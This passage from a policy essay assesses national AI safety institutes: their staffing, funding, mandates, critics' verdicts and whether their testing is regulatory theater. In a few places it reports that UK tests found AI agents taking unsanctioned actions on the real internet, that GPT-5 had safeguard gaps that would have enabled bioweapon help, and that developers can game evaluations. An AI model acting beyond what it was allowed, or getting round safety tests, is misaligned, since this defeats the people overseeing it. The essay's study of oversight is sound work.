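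South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 with 7 people and had 21 about five months later, but it was filling posts that the government had planned from the outset. It aimed to have 30 researchers by the end of 2025. ZDNet Korea reported a 2025 budget of 7.2 billion won for running costs and 11.6 billion won for research on safety technology, together about 15% of the British institute's budget.

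Japan opened its institute about six weeks after the prime minister announced it, according to Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026). Kenji Hiramoto, its deputy director, explained that much of the groundwork existed because the government was already drafting AI guidelines for business. Expansion has been much slower. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported in December that a draft of the government's first basic plan on AI proposed doubling the staff. The draft called for doing so "immediately", starting from roughly 30 people, according to The Legal Wire.

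In February 2026, Hiramoto still counted about 20 full-time staff and 10 who also held other posts. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that the Cabinet revised the plan on 14 July, partly in response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and called for a substantial expansion of the institute's capabilities. It is unclear whether the staff had doubled by then, but the government had called for the same expansion twice in seven months, so the first was probably unfinished.

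| Country | Starting point | Later point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | New taskforce, spring 2023 | 130 staff, end of 2024 | Under two years |
| South Korea | 7 staff, November 2024 | 21 staff, spring 2025 | About five months |
| Japan | New institute, February 2024 | About 30 staff, a third of them part-time, February 2026 | Two years |
| United States | $10m, fiscal 2024 | $10m, fiscal 2026 | No growth in two years |

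### How an institute loses its value as an option

Staff are what a small institute is most likely to lose before a government needs to expand it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants experts to join the American body for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. That may be the only way to attract people who could earn more elsewhere, but it means they are expected to leave. If the average stay is two years, a team of 20 has to replace about ten people a year, and a one-year hiring freeze would leave it without about half its members and much of what they knew.

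Part-time staff are also less certain to be available. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) list its director, Akiko Murakami, as an executive vice president and data chief at the insurance group Sompo Holdings, which would presumably also want her full attention in a crisis involving AI.

Tests go out of date even if nobody leaves. UK AISI's private biology questions, for example, no longer challenge the best models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says Britain needs to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its expertise at the frontier. An institute funded just enough to stay open may keep its software and office but lose its knowledge of current models.

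A change of mandate can remove part of an institute's capacity in a day. When the British institute began, officials told the Lords committee that it would study harms to society, such as manipulation and loss of trust, and would need ethicists to do so. In February 2025 its name changed from "safety" to "security", and it took on a stronger role in national security and crime. It kept some of its earlier interests, and published a study of chatbot persuasion that December. But a later government that wanted to regulate discrimination by AI, for example, would find less to build on than one worried about hacking. So s depends on which danger arrives, and a single figure for the whole institute can mislead.

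The American body has had three names in three years. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" in June 2025 and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He wanted the renamed body to strengthen American innovation and look for threats in foreign AI. The latest name contains "Super Intelligence", presumably because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* described the order in September 2026.

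The renamings did surprisingly little damage to the testing. The institute outlived the executive order that created it, kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added three more developers in May 2026. This is the best evidence that an institute can survive a hostile change of government with much of its capacity intact. But its annual funding stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tests improved greatly. A government that wanted to expand it would have good agreements with developers to build on, but only a small staff.

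The Japan AI Safety Institute may never have offered much of a base for later expansion. Two years after it opened, its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) still listed developing in-house testing skills as a future direction. Japan would mostly have to create the capacity to test frontier models, although it could do so inside an existing office.

The British government replaced its AI Council instead of expanding it. The council, a group of outside experts, had advised ministers before the taskforce existed. Camrose told the Lords committee that the council was always preparing for its next quarterly meeting or responding to the last one, which was too slow for AI. The government let the council end in 2023 and kept its members' knowledge by moving them into a looser pool of advisers. The council itself was no use as a foundation for the taskforce, which the government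 built separately. An institute that mainly holds meetings and publishes guides could also be replaced instead of expanded.

### What makes expansion possible

In November 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute called the government's plan to establish it in law a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. That law has not passed, so a future government could still close or redirect the institute without asking Parliament. A statute would make either harder, though it wouldn't guarantee money. The American bill would give the US institute $20 million a year, twice its present funding. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment proposing that sum because nobody could yet know exactly how much it would need. Legislators will often have this difficulty before a crisis, so it may be more practical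 to agree in advance on events that would release extra money, such as a serious incident or a model that passes a set level of ability.

**Freedom to hire.** Camrose said that most of the British institute's budget went on its own people and outside experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing leading technical people into government for less than they could earn in industry. A government needs a way to hire such people quickly, since a normal civil service competition could last longer than the crisis. Japan relies heavily on staff borrowed from ministries, companies and national laboratories, which is fast, but their employers can ask for them back.

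**Clearance and secure premises.** Officials cannot share intelligence about a weapons threat with testers who have no security clearance, and developers are unlikely to send an unreleased model to an ordinary office. The British institute spent part of its first budget on highly secure premises. The American body's 2025 mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so it needs help from other agencies with classified ones. A government can't wait for vetting in the week after an attack, so even a few staff who already have clearance would be valuable.

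**Working test infrastructure** is the easiest of the five conditions for a small country to borrow. The British institute spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests. It evaluated 16 models in its first year and could then run several testing exercises at once. Its Inspect toolkit is free, and so is the testing software that Japan's institute released in September 2025 and is now improving with about ten companies. However, someone has to know how to run the software safely, and people lose that skill if they don't use it.

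Japan's institute has a partnership agreement with four national research bodies, which advise it and carry out joint studies with it. If it had to grow quickly, it could ask them for scientists without negotiating terms first. But it also answers to a council representing 12 ministries and agencies, which might take a long time to agree on what the scientists should do. Agreements with developers are less dependable. Britain's did not protect its institute from the White House's request in September 2026.

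### Hiring after a crisis instead

A critic can reply that a government doesn't need to keep an institute, because it could hire or contract for the same skills after something goes wrong. Japan opened an institute in six weeks, and South Korea tripled its staff in five months. There is also now a market for testing: Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 12,500 jobs in the British industry that checks AI systems, which includes the evaluator Apollo Research. A small state might also get help without paying for a laboratory, since 10 Downing Street has offered other countries the British institute's expertise.

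If this reply is right, B in the test is lower. Suppose B is £500 million because the institute brings oversight ten months sooner, and each month is worth £50 million. If contractors could do the work six months after the crisis, the institute would save only six months and B would be £300 million. An institute that cost £50 million would then need s to be above 0.83. If contractors could start after four months, B would be £200 million, and the institute wouldn't be worth its cost even if all its capacity survived.

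Opening an office in six weeks doesn't give a government the ability to test models, and a team that is already trained can work much faster. The Indian Express reported that the British institute published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Britain's first taskforce spent months hiring researchers before it could test anything. A government that started hiring on the day Anthropic announced Mythos would probably have had no findings of its own until after Anthropic released its next model.

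Contractors may also be hard to get when a government most needs them. After a serious incident, other governments and the developers will try to hire the same few firms. Some of those firms already work for the developers, and a government without its own testers would struggle to judge their reports. Britain would presumably deal with its own emergency before helping other countries.

The reply is nonetheless fairly strong for a country whose institute can't test unreleased models. Its staff would not have produced findings on Mythos in six days either, because they had no access to it. They could save the government only the time it takes to find people, clear them and set up the equipment. The reply is weak for Britain, which would have to rebuild a team that other governments now hope to borrow.

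### The smallest version worth keeping

A country that accepts both arguments could keep much less than a full institute. About ten people might be enough:

- Five or six engineers maintain the software and a secure testing room, and test an open-weight model every few months to stay in practice.
- Two or three specialists in hacking and biology have security clearance and know whom to call in the intelligence services.
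- One or two people look after agreements with developers, universities, testing firms and other institutes.

The government would also need a law, or at least a standing decision by ministers, that lets it hire quickly and release money after a defined event. Each year, the team could practice doubling in size on paper to find out which step takes longest. If security vetting takes longest, for example, the government could vet some university researchers in advance.

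The Institute for Progress estimates a cost of $350,000 a year per expert, so ten people would cost about £2.6 million a year, or £13 million over five years, before any spending on compute. With the original invented figures for p and B, the team would pay for itself if s were above 0.13. Its small size makes s less certain, because one resignation could end its work on biology. But h should be close to zero if the team tells the public that it is a reserve and that it does not check developers' claims, and if no minister or company suggests otherwise.

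The £10 million institute from the first example would have to deliver nearly four times as much of the head start to be worth its price. It could do that if its testers had worked on recent unreleased models, but few institutes outside Britain and the United States seem to have such testers. Without them, a government needs some other benefit, such as advice it uses now, to justify the extra spending.

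## How particular institutes have been judged

Most published verdicts on AI safety institutes concern the British one, UK AISI. The same four questions can be used to compare all the institutes: whether the institute has published anything that developers had not already said, whether it has contradicted a developer, who has used its work, and what auditors, parliaments, researchers or journalists have concluded about it. Only UK AISI has a long enough record for all four to be answered, and it also has the best chance of favorable answers.

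### What UK AISI has added to the public record

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that protection against misuse varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. A developer can test its own safeguards by attacking them, but few people would trust it to compare them with a competitor's. A public body with access to several companies' models can make that comparison more credibly.

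The report also covered subjects that developers have less reason to study together, such as how people use AI for political information and emotional support. Some of its findings soon went out of date. The institute had found growth in the skills a model would need to act on its own, but no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Eight months later it published the test runs in which agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the real internet. This suggests that the institute wanted to do more than reassure people, because it could have let the earlier finding stand.

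UK AISI's most useful results may be the ones that reached the developer first. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. This is good evidence that the testing changed a product, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 had no other vulnerabilities.

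UK AISI tends to contradict developers indirectly, by publishing results that are hard to reconcile with their claims. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outside targets, where readers notice the conflict only if they compare the institute's result with OpenAI's.

### Who has used its findings

The Indian Express reported that security experts widely cited the institute's findings on Claude Mythos and that the Trump administration considered vetting rules resembling the British approach. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after the Mythos tests. She planned to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Her successors in government have also used the institute, most visibly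 when the prime minister quoted its November letter to MPs.

Its findings can also increase pressure for rules. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) linked the August debate about compulsory testing to the unsanctioned actions the institute had documented.

People who summarise someone else's test can easily leave out its limits. CEPA wrote that the institute had warned in its Mythos evaluation that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute was more cautious in its own report because its simulated networks had no defenders. CEPA's exaggeration made the model sound more dangerous, so it alarmed readers instead of reassuring them.

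The UK government also uses the institute's work to reassure the public. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes practical uses, such as informing policy and helping companies decide what to release, and then says the work gives the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". The test results can't support that claim, because a government could pay for excellent tests and ignore them all.

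### The Ada Lovelace Institute changes its complaint

The harshest early verdict came in May 2024 from the Ada Lovelace Institute, after conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations. It concluded that UK AISI's approach was "so far failing to provide appropriate assurance" that AI systems were safe, and gave three reasons:

- **Tests are easy to game.** A developer can train a model on the test questions, or choose the tests on which the model does well.
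- **Results apply to one version.** Small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a company could show testers one model and sell the public something that behaves differently.
- **Safety depends on use.** A test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it, because the app's safety also depends on where people use it and how they respond to it.

Limited access made these problems worse. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it had asked for. Where UK AISI did have access, its testers could usually only send prompts to the model, and they could not examine the training data.

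Some of this criticism is now out of date. UK AISI has private test questions that developers can't train on, and it tested Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. Sandle reported that by August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was claiming early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, but the White House showed the following month how fragile that access was. The objection about versions still applies whenever a developer changes a model after the test. The objection about use also stands, but it matters less for the claims that UK AISI mostly checks. A claim that a model can't help someone build a weapon, for example, is about the model itself, whichever app people use to reach it.

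The Ada Lovelace Institute went too far when it called evaluations meaningless without the power to block a release. The flaws UK AISI found in GPT-5 were fixed, although OpenAI had no legal duty to act on the findings. Testers can find problems without the power to block a release, though that power affects what happens next.

The Ada Lovelace Institute followed this up with a literature review and interviews with developers, private evaluators and academics. It found that evaluations could be useful but were not enough on their own to show that a product was safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* lists its recommendations, including certification for independent testers and investment in better methods. In August 2025 it proposed five questions that a British AI bill should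 answer, among them how the government could know whether a system was safe to deploy, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). UK AISI had been open for almost two years by then, so the Ada Lovelace Institute evidently did not think UK AISI's tests had answered that question.

By July 2026, MLex reported, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited UK AISI with "world-class technical capacity" but said UK AISI still relied on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. It therefore called for a regulator that could compel access. In 2024 it had complained that the tests could not show whether a system was safe, which is close to the charge of theater. It now accepts that UK AISI can identify risks but objects that nobody has to do anything about them, which is a charge of weakness.

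### One researcher's six ratings

In April 2026, Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon published a more systematic assessment, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI by standards from political theory. He rated each one strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. The table shows his ratings for UK AISI and three of the others.

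| Dimension and what it asks | UK AISI | Developers' voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | US regulation of medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can the people affected accept the public reasons for decisions? | Strained | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: does someone have to explain their conduct and face consequences? | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: can an outside body correct or stop an AI system? | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
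| Non-domination: can the people affected contest decisions? | Strained | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: do decisions happen at the right level of government? | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: would the arrangement survive a shock? | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

Rost rated UK AISI's legitimacy as strained because ministers created it without legislation, changed its mandate and left out subjects such as discrimination. He rated its accountability as adequate because it publishes reports, gives away its testing software and answers to a parliamentary committee. But he noted that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. His definition of accountability requires a body that can impose consequences, and UK AISI can't impose any on a developer. The rating makes more sense if it describes how well the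 institute answers to Parliament.

The corrigibility ratings look odd because UK AISI is rated failing, while the voluntary commitments of the companies it tests are rated only strained. Rost gave the companies credit for being able to change their own models. They keep that ability when UK AISI tests them, so the difference seems to come from how he applied the question in each case. He conceded that a reviewer could reasonably rate the voluntary commitments as failing too, in which case UK AISI would do at least as well as they do on all six dimensions.

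Rost warned that these were one person's judgments. He also devised the framework himself and wants other analysts to test it. His worry that companies could withdraw cooperation at any time proved well founded five months later, when UK AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1. He also described the United States as having withdrawn from joint testing, but the British and American institutes later evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 together.

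The ratings are weak evidence about whether the institutes are regulatory theater, because none of the six questions covers whether a test would expose a false claim. Rost comes closest to addressing this when he compares AI with nuclear inspection. He argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as a reactor, whereas tests of an AI model can show that an ability is present but can't prove that it is absent.

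### "Highly effective", but exposed

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri called UK AISI "highly effective". Their evidence is that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities, brought technical talent into government, and built tools used by others, including several national institutes. Much of this evidence comes from the government. They cite the annual report of the institute's parent department for the vulnerabilities and the institute's blog for the tools. The claims may still be true, but an annual report is unlikely to include dangers that the institute missed.

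Their second judgment, which requires no inside information, is that UK AISI should do more work that doesn't depend on seeing models before release, such as research on how to verify what AI systems and agents have done. The institute built its work around that access, which the White House had just shown it could interrupt. They think Britain would be a credible host for this research because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. They also warn the institute against spreading its staff too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder, although it already gives out grants.

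Journalists have mostly been favourable. Mint stressed that the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest, which is true of its funding but leaves out its dependence on developers for access. Mint also reported that staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements and that many privately want more government intervention. If that is right, many staff do not see the institute's tests as a substitute for regulation. CEPA's article is also favourable, but it was written by a Google Public Policy Fellow, and UK AISI tests Google's models. It quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. He doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

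Members of Parliament have praised the institute too, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee evidently does not regard the institute's voluntary testing as independent verification of safety claims.

All these assessments have relied largely on what UK AISI, its department or the developers chose to disclose. Nobody has published an outside comparison of UK AISI's confidential test reports with the flaws later found in the same models. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, could make this comparison using security-cleared staff. It could then publish the percentage of those flaws that the institute had caught, without naming any company.

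### The American record

The American institute has fewer public results. The clearest are its findings about flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI used to fix the product, and its report on GLM-5.2, which contradicted a Chinese developer.

Critics have judged the institute mostly on how it came about. National Review alleged regulatory capture without examining any of the institute's tests. The Associated Press's report that the institute had stopped publishing research is more serious. The institute may be testing more models than ever, but without published research, outsiders could not tell whether its results ever go against an American company.

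### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's institute has mainly published advice on how to test AI, along with free testing software. Its main users are probably companies. None of this work checks a particular company's claims, so the institute has had little opportunity to contradict a developer. The clearest judgment of it is the Japanese government's repeated call to enlarge it, and the institute still lists in-house testing among its future tasks. It would be hard to accuse such a body of theater, but a company could still say that it follows the official guides, and some customers might think the government had checked its product.

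South Korea's institute has a better claim to be a tester, though only of models that are already public. It compared a model from the Korean company Kakao with foreign ones more credibly than Kakao could have, but the result favored Kakao. The institute has no well-known result that went against a leading developer. Korean legislators wrote such an institute into the AI Basic Act before it had any results for them to judge. The best test of the institute's independence would be how it treats a Korean model that does badly.

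Singapore's contribution is easier to identify. Its institute led a multilingual exercise that found uneven safeguards across languages, a result that a developer testing mostly in English is unlikely to have published. The finding goes against any general claim that a model's safeguards work, although the exercise was about methods and did not accuse a particular company. The exercise's main users are researchers and other institutes, which can reuse the translated prompts. No one seems to have independently assessed whether the institute's work has made any product safer. The institute presents most of its work as research, so people have little reason to mistake that work for approval of a model.

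### Canada, India and France

Canada, India and France have published much less about leading AI models, and none of their institutes is known for having contradicted a developer.

Kendall's plan to work with Canada suggests that Britain expects something from the partnership, but that expectation is about what Canada's institute could do later. Canadian legislators have had little reason to examine the institute closely since their AI bill lapsed. A parliamentary question about which models it has tested, like the one a British MP or peer asked in January 2026, would be an easy way to start.

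India's institute is even harder to judge. The New York Times listed it among bodies similar to the British one, but the two may share little more than a name. No minister or developer seems to have publicly relied on the Indian institute's tests. If nobody presents it as a check, it can't be theater, however little it does.

France differs because the EU's AI Act already gives the AI Office legal powers over developers there, so a French institute that tested nothing would leave a smaller gap than an idle institute elsewhere. But Rost rates the Act as strained on accountability, partly because only three of the 27 member states had named both of their required national authorities by early 2025. France was also on Kendall's list of partners, so the French researchers may contribute more to joint work than they publish under their own name.

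### Australia and Kenya

Australia's institute is the youngest with a public record, and it has no well-known published result that contradicts a developer. The government drew on it in the review of the Medicare breach, but OpenAI had not alerted it directly, which is perhaps the harshest judgment of it so far. Ministers still want the institute to carry out the compulsory checks in their planned law, though it has had little time to earn that confidence. Until it publishes some results, Australians can't tell whether these checks would catch a false claim.

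Kenya belongs to the international network, but no clear public evidence shows that it has a working institute. Membership doesn't prove that it does, since Australia also joined without one. The New York Times left Kenya out of its list of countries that had formed institutes similar to Britain's, but that list was incomplete and also left out South Korea. Kenya is not known to have evaluated a leading model or had a dispute with a developer. It could still be useful to the network, for example by helping to write and judge test questions in Kiswahili, though a few university researchers could do that without an institute. Kenya's membership is probably better evidence of its diplomatic interest in AI than of its ability to test it.

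### When having an institute counts as success

Some country comparisons make this problem worse by giving credit for an institute's existence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries, not including Kenya, on 22 indicators of how ready they are to govern frontier AI. Each indicator is graded on a five-level scale from S (highest) to D (lowest). The report does not total the grades or rank the countries, but under its criteria a government can do well without testing anything.

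Having a national AI safety institute is enough for a country to get a C on the indicator for coordination and regulatory bodies. On the indicator for safety research, having a national research body is enough for a B. To get an A, the country also needs only one official research report since 2024 and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. The criteria do not assess the quality of the research.

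Joining the international network can also raise a country's grade. A country that takes part in UN or OECD discussions and in the international standards committee on AI gets a B for international participation, and an A if it also joins the network. The World Internet Conference counts an A as a "relatively stable" arrangement, so an institute with two employees could help its country reach that level on two indicators without running a model.

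The assessment is better than these examples suggest. Some of its indicators call for evidence of action, such as published test results or official decisions that restricted a system. It also found that countries did better on institutions and organisation, where about 51% of grades were S or A, than on technical safety and evaluation, where 34% were. Only 5 of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed.

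But even the indicators for testing record only whether results exist, not what a test could have detected. An easy comparison with old models could receive the same credit as UK AISI's work on Astra. Zeng Yi, one of the project's two leaders, is affiliated with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so an interested party helped decide that institutes should count.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like UK AISI, but they cite the British government's 2024 announcement of an international network, and some of its members had no institute at the time. According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute found a related weakness in how the British public sector governs its own use of AI. It reported limited evidence that current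 assurance methods work and heavy reliance on self-assessment.

A better comparison would use the number of developers' claims each institute checked, the number it found to be false, and the number of dangers its tests missed that were discovered later. Most governments could not currently provide any of these figures.

### The institutes against the three conditions

The table applies the three conditions for regulatory theater to each institute. "No evidence" means that the public record doesn't settle the matter, so it counts neither for nor against the institute. Nobody has measured how much any institute's work reassures people, so the last column notes only signs of reassurance.

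| Institute | Does someone present it as a check? | Would the result be much the same if the claim were false? | Does it reassure people too much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes: ministers, and developers in system cards | No for safeguards and many hacking abilities; largely yes for hidden abilities and behaviour outside tests | Not measured; government statements in September 2026 point that way |
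| US | Yes: developers in system cards | No for the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent and its tests of open-weight models; no evidence on recent closed models | Not measured |
| Japan | Mostly no: it publishes guides and tools | No evidence: few published tests of its own | No evidence |
| South Korea | Yes: it publishes safety comparisons | Partly: the Kakao comparison was easy to win; no evidence on most other evaluations | No evidence |
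| Singapore | Mostly no: it presents its tests as research on methods | No: its joint tests found uneven safeguards | No evidence |
| Canada | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| India | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| France | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Australia | Yes: ministers, who also plan to give it compulsory checks | No evidence: no well-known published results | No evidence |
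| Kenya | No evidence of a working institute | Not applicable without one | No evidence |
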